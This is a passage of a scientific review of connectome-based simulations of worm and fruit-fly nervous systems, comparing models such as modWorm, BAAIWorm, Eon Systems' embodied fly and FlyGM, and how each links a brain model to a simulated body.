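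In modWorm, the network can produce a crawling rhythm even before feedback is added. The team injected a steady current into two pairs of neurons, the PLM touch neurons in the tail and the AVB command neurons. The motor neurons began to oscillate with a period of about 1.8 seconds, and the worm moved forward. The input had no rhythm, unlike the pulses in the c302 demonstration. However, the team had searched for the current strengths that moved the worm farthest, so the input was tuned, although the properties of individual neurons were not.

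The same steady input gave different movements in different fluids. In a fluid as thick as the gel that worms crawl on, the body formed the usual S-shaped wave. In a thinner fluid resembling water, it made C-shaped strokes, roughly as real worms do. The mechanics of the body and fluid can therefore cause a change of gait, so such a change does not prove that stretch feedback is responsible. The model produces both gaits only within a limited range of viscosity and body stiffness, and at many other combinations its movement breaks down.

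For proprioception, Kim and colleagues use a method they call *inverse integration*. Normally the model calculates muscle forces from neuron voltages, which can be written as

$$E(t) = M\,V(t)$$

where $V$ lists the 279 voltages, $E$ lists the muscle forces and $M$ describes how strongly each neuron drives each muscle. Inverse integration runs this step backwards and asks which voltages would have produced a given set of forces. Many answers are possible, because there are more neurons than muscles. The method chooses the smallest set of voltages that fits the forces best, using the pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$:

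$$V_E(t) = M^{+}E(t)$$

Suppose two neurons drive one muscle equally, and the force is the sum of their voltages. A force of 2 could come from voltages of 2 and 0, or 3 and −1, but the method picks 1 and 1. It gives nothing to neurons that don't drive a muscle, so the feedback enters the network through the motor neurons. The model then adds the result to the current voltages after a delay $t_d$, scaled by a factor $\alpha$:

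$$V(t) \rightarrow V(t) + \alpha V_E(t - t_d)$$

The team first tested the method by applying a wave of external force along the body, converting it to voltages and letting the nervous system produce movement in response. They described each posture as a mixture of six basic body shapes, called eigenworms, and measured the error as the difference from the mixture in freely moving worms. When the wave acted on the body directly, the error was about 20% whatever the wave's period. When it passed through the nervous system, the error fell to 4.6% for forward movement and 3.6% for backward movement, at a period of about two seconds. Both are within the 6.7% range the team measured for real worms. The network seems to respond best to rhythms close to the worm's own.

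They next started the worm moving with an injected current or an outside force, switched on the feedback and gradually removed the original stimulus. The worm kept moving on feedback alone, and a feedback delay of about half a second gave the most lifelike pattern. In this model, either steady stimulation or feedback alone can sustain crawling. The published tests vary the delay but do not compare the same stimulus with the feedback on and off, so they don't show how much the feedback contributes when both are present.

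It is also debatable whether this feedback counts as sensing the body. modWorm calculates it from the muscle forces, assuming that the surroundings push back in proportion to them, and does not use the body's actual shape. The feedback is therefore more like a delayed copy of the motor command than the signal from a stretch receptor. Holding the simulated worm still would not change it. Bending a real worm's midsection by force moves its tail, but in modWorm the experimenter would have to enter that force separately.

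The strongest evidence for modWorm comes from removing neurons. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 published experiments in which biologists had destroyed particular neurons and then touched the worm, and the results qualitatively matched 19 of them. Removing random pairs of neurons had no effect on average. The model also predicted that a worm without the neuron AVA could barely move forward after a touch on the tail, which contradicts AVA's textbook role as a command neuron for backward movement.

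The team then destroyed AVA in live worms and touched their tails. The worms averaged 19 micrometres per second, close to the model's 13 and far below the roughly 142 of intact animals. Sixteen of the 26 worms also moved backward for at least a second, as the model had in about half its runs. Other researchers had already reported signs that AVA plays a part in forward movement, but few connectome simulations have had a prediction tested this directly.

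Even modWorm does not simulate physical contact with the skin. The team represents a touch by injecting current into the appropriate touch neurons, so the model's boundary on the input side is at the sensory neurons.

### BAAIWorm and the problem of tuning

In OpenWorm's and modWorm's simulations so far, nothing in the surroundings guides the worm. Adding such guidance is a separate task. *Modeling Behavioral Experiment Interaction and Environmental Stimuli for a Synthetic C. elegans* (Mujika, Leškovský and colleagues, 2017) noted that earlier work had usually modelled one type of stimulus, using only part of the worm's network.

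BAAIWorm closes the loop between the worm and its environment. Lei Ma's team at Peking University described the model in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model's sensory neurons respond to the concentration of an attractant, a chemical that worms move toward. The network's output contracts the muscles of a soft three-dimensional body, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the neurons sense next. The simulated worm approaches the attractant in a zigzag, as real worms do.

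Approaching a source this way is good evidence that the sensory signal influences the muscles, evidence that a worm crawling on injected current can't provide. It is weaker evidence that the worm's wiring produces the behaviour, because builders can adjust a model until it does what they want. Kim and colleagues place BAAIWorm among the models that use machine learning to match known behaviour. They write that such models generally compromise elsewhere, for example by using only part of the connectome, simplifying the neurons, or omitting proprioception or the environment. The last criticism doesn't apply to BAAIWorm, but the concern about tuning is reasonable, and modWorm provides a test of it.

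Kim and colleagues first replaced modWorm's connectome with a more recent one, which more than halved the average error. They then adjusted individual connection strengths to match real forward crawling as closely as possible.

| Version of modWorm | Forward error | Backward error | Response to a touch near the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% | 12.2% | Backward (correct) |
| Newer connectome | 6.4% | 4.8% | Backward (correct) |
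| Newer connectome, tuned for forward crawling | 1.9% | 14.6% | Forward (wrong) |
| Original with simplified synapses | 11.7% | 14.3% | Forward (wrong) |

Tuning produced the best forward crawling of any version but ruined the escape from a touch near the head. A close match to one behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's connection strengths are right. BAAIWorm's zigzag would be stronger evidence that its connection strengths are right if the same network also reversed when touched, without further tuning. The newer connectome improved movement in both directions, which suggests that better wiring data helped more broadly than fitting to one behaviour.

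For the last row of the table, Kim and colleagues changed the neuron model so that synapses responded instantly to voltage, instead of building up and decaying over time. The worm's postures were about as accurate as before, but it moved much more slowly and went forward wherever it was touched, problems that could not be detected from posture scores alone.

### What the worm models leave out

These models simulate a worm's crawling and omit most of its other bodily functions. OpenWorm has so far only proposed adding the pharynx (63 cells), the intestine (20 cells) and the egg-laying circuit (28 cells).

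The project's reasons are mostly about the order of work. Its roadmap starts with the riskiest scientific step, working out each neuron type's electrical properties from the genes it expresses. The sensory loop comes next, followed by the organs, which depend on that loop. There is also an anatomical reason for leaving out the pharynx: its 20 neurons have few connections with the rest of the nervous system, so omitting them probably has little effect on a model of crawling.

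Leaving out peptide signalling is harder to excuse. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* cites a map of 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors. Gleeson and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that c302 did not support peptides or monoamines, although the project had already collected data on them. They expected to build this support on their existing analogue synapses, but it is still a proposal in the current roadmap. Kim and colleagues left peptides out of modWorm because they wanted a basic model containing only the dominant processes. They did test inhibition by tyramine, a monoamine. As they expected, it made little difference to straight crawling, because tyramine mainly affects the sharp turn in the worm's escape response.

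The missing organs also matter because some of the worm's rhythms start outside its nervous system. Experiments in OpenWorm's reference list show that the pharynx keeps pumping after a laser has destroyed its neurons. Calcium levels in the intestine's cells also rise and fall without outside signals, and these waves coordinate the muscle contractions of defecation about every 50 seconds. A simulation could include all 302 neurons and every body-wall muscle and still never perform this behaviour, because the signal that starts it comes from the intestine.

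## Fly brains cut at the neck and attached to a ready-made walking controller

Unlike the worm models, which connect a nervous system to muscles, the fly model behind most later projects has no muscles or body. Shiu and colleagues simulated only the 127,400 neurons then available in the FlyWire brain map. In each experiment, they made selected sensory neurons fire at a set average rate for one simulated second and recorded how fast every other neuron fired. Other teams have since put brains like this one into simulated bodies by cutting the nervous system at the neck and attaching a controller that could already make the body walk.

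### Testing a brain without a body

Shiu and colleagues began with feeding because the brain map contains both ends of the circuit. Taste neurons from the proboscis enter the brain, and the motor neurons that move the proboscis leave from it, so a simulated signal can travel from a taste to a muscle command. Simulating walking would require descending neurons, and FlyWire contains only the parts of them inside the brain.

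Driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 spikes per second activated 45 neurons in the model, and driving them at 200 activated 455. Stronger drive also made MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the rostrum (the largest segment of the proboscis), fire faster. When the team drove the taste neurons on one side only, the MN9 on the opposite side fired faster. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which bend the proboscis toward the side with the food.

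The team tested the model's predictions with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. Their largest test covered 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. For each type, they activated the cells in the model at 50 spikes per second and noted whether MN9 fired. They then activated the same cells in ten live flies and checked whether the rostrum lifted.

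| | Rostrum lifted in flies | Rostrum did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the rostrum, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted movement for one other type.

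This test is probably the source of a figure that has been quoted more widely than the paper. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a launch announcement in which the company Eon Systems says the brain model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". If the figure comes from the 106 cell types, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether switching on one type of cell lifts one segment of the proboscis. The paper's overall figure is the 91% of 164 predictions given earlier, which falls to 84% without the test of 106 cell types. All of these predictions concern feeding or grooming the antennae, not walking.

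Some of the smaller tests were harder to pass by luck. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e cells help attract flies to low salt. In the model, these cells reduced MN9's firing but could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. In live flies, activating Ir94e cells likewise reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution but did not stop the flies from eating one twenty times stronger. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both solutions, as the model predicted.

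The team also silenced eleven types of neuron in thirsty flies and offered them water. The experiment confirmed the model's predictions for five of the six types it had marked as necessary for extending the proboscis and four of the five it had marked as unnecessary.

In the grooming circuit, touch neurons in the antenna activate a descending neuron called aDN1, which makes the fly brush its antennae with its front legs. The model predicted that only one of two groups of touch neurons would strongly activate aBN1, an important intermediate cell, and recordings of calcium signals in live flies confirmed this. Both groups connect directly to aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78, but in the model three inhibitory neurons cancel most of the second group's effect. Simulating the network was therefore more useful here than reading the synapse counts, from which one would expect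 both groups to activate aBN1.

The results depend on an assumption about glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. About 24% of the brain's neurons probably use it, and Shiu and colleagues treated all of them as inhibitory. When they treated these neurons as excitatory instead, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the large test rose from 1% to 16%.

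They also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong, and prefer to compare rates between conditions. Such errors matter little when testing whether MN9 fires at all, but much more when converting a descending neuron's firing rate into a walking speed.

### Two fly bodies

Two detailed fly bodies are available to attach, and both run in the MuJoCo physics engine. One is NeuroMechFly, from EPFL, a Swiss university. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, which added vision, smell and sticky feet. Vaxenburg and colleagues built the other, flybody. The table counts joints by degrees of freedom, the separate axes around which a joint can turn.

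| | NeuroMechFly v2 | flybody |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the shape | X-ray scan of a female fly | Microscope images of a dismantled female fly |
| Degrees of freedom | 87: legs 66, antennae 18, neck 3 | 102, across the whole body |
| Standard control signals | 42 leg joint angles and 6 adhesion switches | 59 for walking, 12 for flight |
| Wings | Shape only | Movable, with simulated lift and drag |
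| Proboscis and abdomen | Shape only | Movable |
| Adhesion | Feet, on or off | Feet and mouth, adjustable strength |
| Senses | Vision, smell, joint state, ground contact | Vision, balance, joint state, touch |

The NeuroMechFly counts come from the joint list in *The NeuroMechFly Model* and from *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments*, both by EPFL. Each leg has seven driven axes, and the outer segments of the foot bend passively. The model includes the shapes of the wings, proboscis, abdomen and halteres (small balancing organs), but the list has no joints for them. Wang-Chen and colleagues write that flight, feeding and egg laying are possible within their software but "not yet implemented".

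Flybody simulates flight by approximating the forces of air on a moving wing. Its wings are rigid, unlike real ones, and the calculation ignores the detailed swirling of the air. To compensate, Vaxenburg and colleagues adjusted the strength of the simulated forces until the fly could hover. The fly still flew well when they changed these values by 20%, so the exact values did not matter much.

Both simulated bodies are essentially shells without internal organs, so neither has a gut that could fill during a meal. The X-ray scan behind NeuroMechFly shows muscles, nervous tissue and internal organs, but the model keeps only the outer skeleton and wings. Vaxenburg and colleagues chemically removed the soft tissue before imaging. They weighed the parts of 52 flies and gave each simulated part a uniform density, so the organs contribute only weight.

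The bodies also lack most of the fly's muscles and sense organs. Motors at the joints replace the muscles, and Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that modellers often have to guess the strength of such actuators because it is hard to measure. The software reads joint angles directly from the physics engine instead of simulating the leg's proprioceptive organs.

According to Vaxenburg and colleagues, adding real muscles would require finding where every muscle attaches, modeling how muscles and tendons wrap around the joints, and measuring how each muscle responds to activation. They suggest that in complicated places such as the wing hinge, a learned "virtual muscle" that converts muscle activity to torque may be more practical than modeling the full anatomy.

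### How the bodies walk

NeuroMechFly walks by replaying recorded steps. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a fly in a narrow corridor and extracted steps from 0.3 seconds of straight walking. They discarded the imperfect ones, chose one step for each pair of legs and mirrored it for the opposite side. Six oscillators, one per leg, play these steps back in a loop. An oscillator's phase determines how far through its step the leg is, and its amplitude determines the step's length. Links between the oscillators keep the legs in a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

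The rest of the nervous system only has to supply two numbers, one for each side of the body. If $d$ is the command for one side, that side's oscillators take the amplitude $R$ and frequency $\nu$:

$$R = |d|, \qquad \nu = \begin{cases} \nu_0 & \text{if } d > 0 \\ -\nu_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\nu_0$ is the normal stepping frequency. With a command of 1 on both sides, the fly walks straight. Lowering the left command to 0.4 shortens the steps of the left legs, so the fly curves to the left. A negative left command makes those legs step backward, and the fly turns on the spot.

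Oscillators alone worked well on flat ground but poorly on gaps and blocks, so the team added two corrections that use feedback from the legs. If a foot drops unexpectedly low, as it would in a gap, or a swinging leg hits something, the controller adjusts that leg's movement until the leg is free. In 20 trials on each of four terrains, this hybrid controller stayed fast on both rough and flat ground. NeuroMechFly therefore implements the local loop between a leg's sensors and its movement as a pair of engineered rules rather than as simulated neurons.

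The flybody walking controller is the trained network described earlier, which imitates recordings of real flies. At every time step it receives 286 numbers about the state of the body, along with the steering command. Its gait changes with speed much as a real fly's does, with an average of 3.9 legs on the ground at 1 cm per second and 3.1 at 4 cm per second. It differs from real flies in at least one way, adjusting the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

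Flight uses a separate network, which makes small corrections to a standard wingbeat. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained it on about 43 seconds of recorded flight by a larger relative, *Drosophila hydei*. To make training faster, they locked the legs during flight and the wings during walking. Neither controller can make the fly take off or land, because that requires both legs and wings.

Despite these limits, both packages offer a brain simulation a ready-made connection at the neck.

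### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu now works, used NeuroMechFly's connection to join the brain model to the body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, then walks on and starts to eat. The company's announcement presented this as a brain upload, a description that others dispute.

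The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands for the controllers.
4. The controllers move the body for 15 ms, which changes the sensory input.

The chosen neurons work as control handles, each with its own effect on the body.

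| Neurons | What their activity controls |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| aDN1 | Grooming of the antennae |
| MN9 | Feeding |

All of these are descending neurons except MN9, a motor neuron whose axon leaves from the head, so feeding does not require the missing nerve cord. But the standard NeuroMechFly has no proboscis joint, and Eon Systems do not explain what MN9 moves in their version.

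For walking, the team slightly modified NeuroMechFly's controllers, which they describe as trained to imitate fly behaviour. The simulation contains no nerve cord, but it includes a separate connectome-based model of the visual system, which passes its activity to the brain model. Eon Systems call this activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Threatening visual signals can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not yet implemented escape in the body.

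Synchronising the brain and body every 15 ms is frequent enough for steering. NeuroMechFly's recorded steps last about 135 ms, so the brain and body exchange information about nine times per step. Reading a speed from so short an interval is harder, because a neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in 15 ms. A smooth command therefore requires averaging over a longer time or over several neurons. Eon Systems acknowledge that 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

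Eon Systems considers it a more fundamental problem to decide how strongly a given firing rate should affect the body. The team chose these gains by hand and calls the choices somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the left and right DNa02 neurons differ by 20 spikes per second, and the interface multiplies this difference by a gain and subtracts the result from one side's walking command. With a gain of 0.01, that side's command falls from 1 to 0.8, and the fly curves gently. With a gain of 0.05, it falls to zero, so the legs on that side stop stepping forward and the fly pivots around them. Nothing in the connectome favours one gain over the other, and the brain model's absolute firing rates are too unreliable to use for choosing between them. Eon Systems suggests measuring how each descending neuron's firing relates to behaviour in real flies.

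They defend using so few neurons with an analogy to driving. Someone who knows the positions of a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about its movement without simulating combustion in the engine. Similarly, a few descending neurons may be enough to predict which way a fly will walk.

This is a reasonable argument for predicting a path, but a car is built to respond to a few separate controls, while a fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Eon Systems itself cites research in which neurons that seem to issue a command do so partly by recruiting many others, yet its interface ignores most descending neurons. The analogy also covers only commands from the brain to the body. A driver can feel the car lose its grip on the road, but the post describes no signals about joint position or load returning from the legs to the brain.

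Eon Systems acknowledge most of these limits. They add that the brain model largely lacks hunger, learning and hormones, and that their results do not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. They describe the embodied fly as a platform for research and demonstration.

### FlyGM: the brain map as a trained network

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present FlyGM, a model that keeps the wiring of the FlyWire brain but trains almost everything else. It sends commands directly to the joints of flybody instead of steering a ready-made controller.

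Each neuron in FlyGM holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every control step, the model does the following:

1. A learned input layer, the encoder, compresses the body's sensory signals from 1,253 numbers to 32. It feeds the same 32 numbers to every sensory neuron.
2. Each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses and by whether they excite or inhibit.
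3. A small network, shared by all neurons, calculates the neuron's new state from this sum and from a set of trained values specific to that neuron.
4. A learned output layer, the decoder, converts the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the joints and feet.

In symbols, if $H$ contains the states of all the neurons and $W$ the synaptic weights, the last three steps are

$$M = WH, \qquad H'_v = f(M_v, \eta_v), \qquad a = \mathrm{Dec}(H'_{\text{out}})$$

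where $v$ is a neuron, $\eta_v$ its own trained values and $a$ the commands. Training adjusts the encoder, the function $f$, the values $\eta_v$ and the decoder. It leaves $W$ alone.

The learned layers replace most of the fly's own interface between brain and body. Every sensory neuron receives the same 32 numbers, so a smell neuron gets the same information about the legs as a touch neuron. On the output side, FlyWire has no leg motor neurons, so the decoder receives about 47,600 numbers, 32 from each of roughly 1,500 output neurons, most of them descending neurons. It has to learn to turn these into leg movements, as the nerve cord does in a real fly.

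FlyGM also gets its route from the researchers. Of the 741 non-visual numbers in its walking input, 455 specify where the body should go and how it should be oriented, enough for 65 points along a path. The brain's wiring helps to move the legs, whereas in Eon's fly the simulated brain chooses a direction and a stand-in controller moves the legs.

FlyGM first learns to copy the output of flybody's pretrained controller, then improves through reinforcement learning. Its skill at walking therefore comes indirectly from the same recordings of real flies. After training, it could walk straight, turn, and fly with the help of flybody's standard wingbeat. It could also start walking from rest, settling into a coordinated gait after about 80 ms.

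To test whether the fly's wiring helped, Jin and colleagues trained three other networks the same way. In the rewired control, the connections were shuffled, but each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. The second network had entirely random connections, and the third was a conventional four-layer network with more trainable values than FlyGM. The table shows the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees, at different walking speeds and turning rates.

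| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM with all connections equally strong | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired control | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

FlyGM had the smallest error of the four designs in every condition and learned faster while copying the pretrained controller. The real wiring seems to be a better starting point for this training than a shuffled version.

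The size of the advantage is less certain because FlyGM used synapse counts and signs, while the rewired control treated all connections as equal. The fairer comparison is with the version of FlyGM that also treats them as equal. In the fastest turn, that version's advantage over the rewired control is 2.6 degrees, down from 5.3. When Jin and colleagues also removed the values specific to each neuron, the error in that turn rose to 13.2 degrees, almost the same as the rewired control's. In straight walking, by contrast, the advantage is almost as large without the synapse counts as with them.

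Some of the signs may be wrong. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that made Shiu and colleagues' predictions worse. If glutamate is inhibitory, as Shiu and colleagues assume, nearly a quarter of FlyGM's neurons have the wrong effect on their targets. FlyGM still performs better with signed weights than without them, perhaps because the synapse counts help or because training compensates for the errors.

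The rewired control can also walk. Its orientation error when walking straight is under 8 degrees, even though its connections no longer match any fly's. With learned layers at both ends, a network does not need the fly's wiring to produce a usable gait. FlyGM's success at walking is therefore only weak evidence that a real fly brain controls its legs in this way. The experiment instead measures how useful the wiring is as a structure for machine learning.

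### What a cut at the neck can and cannot test

Cutting at the neck produces recognisable behaviour quickly. Eon's team assembled their simulated fly largely from published parts, and it can walk, turn, groom and feed. The brain model contributes by determining which of the chosen neurons respond to sugar or dust, and the work of Shiu and colleagues gives good reason to trust some of those responses.

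But the controller coordinates the legs. Muñoz Arias states the general finding in the paper's title, "coordination needs stand-ins". NeuroMechFly's oscillators produce a tripod gait whenever both commands are positive, whether they come from 127,400 simulated neurons or from a script that always outputs 1. A smooth walk is therefore no evidence of the brain model's quality. The controller can even hide the model's faults, because it converts a badly wrong firing rate into well-formed steps of the wrong length.

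The cut also removes information from the body that the brain would normally use. In NeuroMechFly, Wang-Chen and colleagues made one simulated fly follow another by sight, using a connectome-based model of the visual system. On flat ground this worked without any signals from the legs, but on blocks the head shook too much for reliable tracking. The team then trained a small network to steady the head using 42 leg joint angles and six ground-contact signals, and the fly could follow its target again. The experiment shows that an interface with only downward commands can fail at a task that seems to depend only on vision, though it does not show how ascending neurons carry leg information in a real fly.

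For some questions, this is not a serious problem. Wang-Chen and colleagues recommend using simple or existing controllers for whatever a study is not about. Someone who wants to know which descending neurons respond to a taste can reasonably use a ready-made controller for the legs. Eon Systems similarly suggest using their fly to predict what a poorly understood descending neuron does from the situations in which it becomes active.

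Studying how a fly coordinates its legs requires a model that includes the nerve cord, which Eon Systems says would be a useful addition to its own model. Minnick and colleagues include the nerve cord in a network of 172,433 neurons, which keeps every parameter of Shiu and colleagues' brain model at its published value.

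## Fly models that include the nerve cord and drive motor neurons

When a model places the boundary between nervous system and body at the sensory and motor neurons instead of the neck, a simulated nerve cord based on the connectome replaces the ready-made walking controller. The builder no longer has to choose how much a descending neuron's firing rate should lengthen a step, because the signal continues into the cord's own wiring. But the builder must now supply an actuator for every joint and a rule for how each sense organ in the leg responds, and the simulated cord has to turn a command into a usable pattern of muscle activity.

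A fly moves each leg with 14 muscles inside the leg and three to five in the body wall, according to *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming*. Around 70 motor neurons drive these muscles, and about 622 local interneurons feed the motor neurons. *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* reports that the steering neuron DNa02 mostly contacts *premotor neurons*, the cells that connect directly to motor neurons, and that it does so for all three pairs of legs. In *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, Cheong, Eichler and colleagues (2026) found that the pathways from descending to motor neurons form modules.

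### A walking rhythm from three neurons

Decapitated flies can walk, so the nerve cord must contain a circuit that turns a steady command into a stepping rhythm. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) describes a candidate. The preprint, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), describes the model in detail. The model covers the part of a male fly's nerve cord that controls the front legs, with 1,318 descending, 3,142 premotor and 144 motor neurons. It does not include the brain, the body or feedback from the legs.

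Each neuron in this model has a firing rate $r$ instead of individual spikes, partly because some premotor neurons in insects do not spike at all:

$$\tau_i \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \left[r_i^{max}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{max}}\Big(I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j - \theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+$$

Here $I_i$ is external input, $w_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, negative if $j$ is inhibitory, and $b$ is a constant shared by all neurons. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a neuron stays silent until its input passes the threshold $\theta_i$. It then responds with gain $a_i$ and levels off at $r_i^{max}$. The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the neuron responds to changes in its input.

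Nobody has measured these four properties for most fly neurons, and the network requires 18,416 values. Pugliese and colleagues drew the values at random from plausible ranges instead of tuning them, repeated each simulation with new draws, and looked for results that recurred.

They then gave a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn and scored the rhythm of the leg motor neurons from 0 to 1. Only 37 averaged above 0.5, while 455 scored zero and 184 produced no activity the team could score. Whether the network produces a rhythm therefore depends on which neuron receives the input. One of the highest-scoring neurons was DNg100, which earlier experiments had identified as a command neuron for walking.

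To find the source of the rhythm, the team silenced one interneuron at a time, usually a weakly active one. If the rhythm survived, they left that neuron out for good, and otherwise they put it back. In 636 of 1,024 runs this process ended with the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). They work as a loop:

1. DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses.
2. E1 excites E2 through 539 synapses.
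3. E2 excites I1 through 71 synapses.
4. I1 inhibits E1 through 531 synapses and E2 through 172, and both fall silent.
5. Without E2's input I1 falls silent too, and DNg100 starts E1 again.

None of the three has a rhythm of its own. The loop oscillates because each neuron takes time to respond, so the inhibition always arrives late. In the simplest version, a ring of three neurons with the same time constant $\tau$, an oscillation that just sustains itself has the frequency

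$$f = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2\pi\tau}$$

With $\tau$ = 20 ms this is 13.8 cycles per second, and Pugliese and colleagues calculate about 14 for their three-neuron circuit. Walking flies take roughly 7 to 15 steps per second. The agreement with real flies is encouraging, but it partly follows from the choice of time constant, since doubling $\tau$ would halve the frequency.

The evidence for the identity of the excitatory neurons is stronger. Silencing E1 or E2 in the full network stopped the rhythm, and the team found both again when it repeated the search in a separate map of a female nerve cord. Other inhibitory neurons can replace I1. The rhythm also persisted with random errors of up to 10% in the synapse counts, which is about the uncertainty of the maps.

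Experiments in decapitated flies supported two predictions. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made seven flies step faster, and stimulating DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied, made the legs of ten flies move rhythmically, similar to the way insects search for a foothold. The preprint reports no test of the most direct prediction, that silencing E1 or E2 in a fly will stop the rhythm that DNg100 drives.

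An independent group led by Salil Bidaye traced connections from several walking commands and found a five-neuron circuit, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). This circuit shares only one neuron with the three-neuron loop, and neither group knows exactly why the circuits differ.

The simulated rhythm was far from a full walking pattern. The left and right front legs had no consistent timing relative to each other, and some muscles needed for walking, such as the main tibia flexors, were inactive or active without rhythm.

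### Fifteen known pathways in a whole nervous system

The network that Minnick and colleagues built from BANC includes the brain, so a test can start at a sense organ, whereas a model of the cord alone has to start from a command. Before giving the network a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly other researchers had already established. They set the criteria for success, then drove the neurons at the start of each pathway and recorded the target.

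To pass, the target had to fire at least 0.1 times per second more than in an undriven control, or by a larger margin if the control was active. The effect also had to disappear in a rewired control and fit what the pathway does in the animal. Seven of the 15 passed.

| Neurons driven | Role in the fly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar sensors of the proboscis | Extend the proboscis, through MN9 | Pass |
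| Bitter sensors | Suppress that extension | Pass |
| LPLC2 (looming detectors) | Fire the giant fibre | Pass |
| LPLC2 together with LC4 | Fire the giant fibre | Pass |
| DNa02 | Steer | Pass |
| PFL3 | Steer | Pass |
| DNg12 | Groom with the front legs | Pass |
| Giant fibre | Fire the jump muscle | Only with an added electrical synapse |
| DNa01 | Steer | Only with background activity, and only from the left |
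| DNp09 | Walk forward | Only with background activity, and with the opposite effect |
| MDN | Walk backward | Drives the legs, but the model has no way to show direction |
| LC4 alone | Fire the giant fibre | Fail at the standard drive |
| Sugar sensors of the legs | Extend the proboscis | Fail |
| LC16 | Retreat | Fail |
| LC10a | Pursue a mate | Fail: the rewired network responds too |

The share of a neuron's input synapses that a pathway supplies separates the successes from the failures fairly well. Among pathways that end on an identified neuron, those that supplied at least 2% could drive it, and seven that supplied 0.03% or less could not. For example, LPLC2 could drive the giant fibre, where it provides 6.5% of the input, but the leg's sugar sensors could not drive MN9, which they reach through relay neurons that provide 0.02% of its input.

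The 2% threshold is a useful rule of thumb for guessing which pathways will conduct in this kind of model. But the exact figure is poorly supported, because hardly any of the tested pathways fall between 0.03% and 2%. LC4, at 2.2%, is just above the threshold. It had no effect when the team drove it at 40 spikes per second and began to have an effect at 80. Minnick and colleagues add that the threshold depends on the model's synaptic weight and firing threshold.

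In the nerve cord, the giant fibre's jump signal fails unless an electrical synapse is added to the model, because its chemical synapses onto the two jump motor neurons are too weak. These synapses, eight on one side and five on the other, make up 0.5% of the motor neurons' input. Each raises a motor neuron's voltage by at most 0.043 mV, so one giant fibre spike raises it by at most about a third of a millivolt, and the threshold is 7 mV away.

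Minnick and colleagues increased the strength of the added connection in steps. At 208 synapse equivalents per side, the motor neuron fired once for every spike of the giant fibre, as expected if about 162 synapses are enough to fire a neuron from rest. At 104, it fired only 19 times per second, presumably because it needed two or more spikes in quick succession. They also tried 52, about 4% of the motor neuron's input, but report that the motor neuron follows the giant fibre only at 104 or above. So the share of input matters only as a proxy for how many synapses are active close together in time.

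Muñoz Arias made a similar repair by having each giant fibre spike raise the motor neuron's voltage by 10.5 mV almost at once. The motor neuron fired 0.2 ms after every spike, close to the 0.3 ms delay in real flies. Even with this repair, the flight muscles' motor neurons, which should also respond during an escape, fired after at most half the spikes in one connectome and none in the other.

Two of the seven passes, those for the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3, are weaker than they look. The criterion was stronger drive to the legs on the stimulated side, which in the simulated body lengthens the steps on that side and turns the fly away from it. In a real fly, stimulating DNa02 shortens the strides on that side and turns the fly toward it. The simulated network is otherwise silent, so it has no activity for DNa02 to reduce. The test therefore shows that the command reaches the correct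 side of the nerve cord, but not that it has the correct effect there.

### From motor neurons to moving legs

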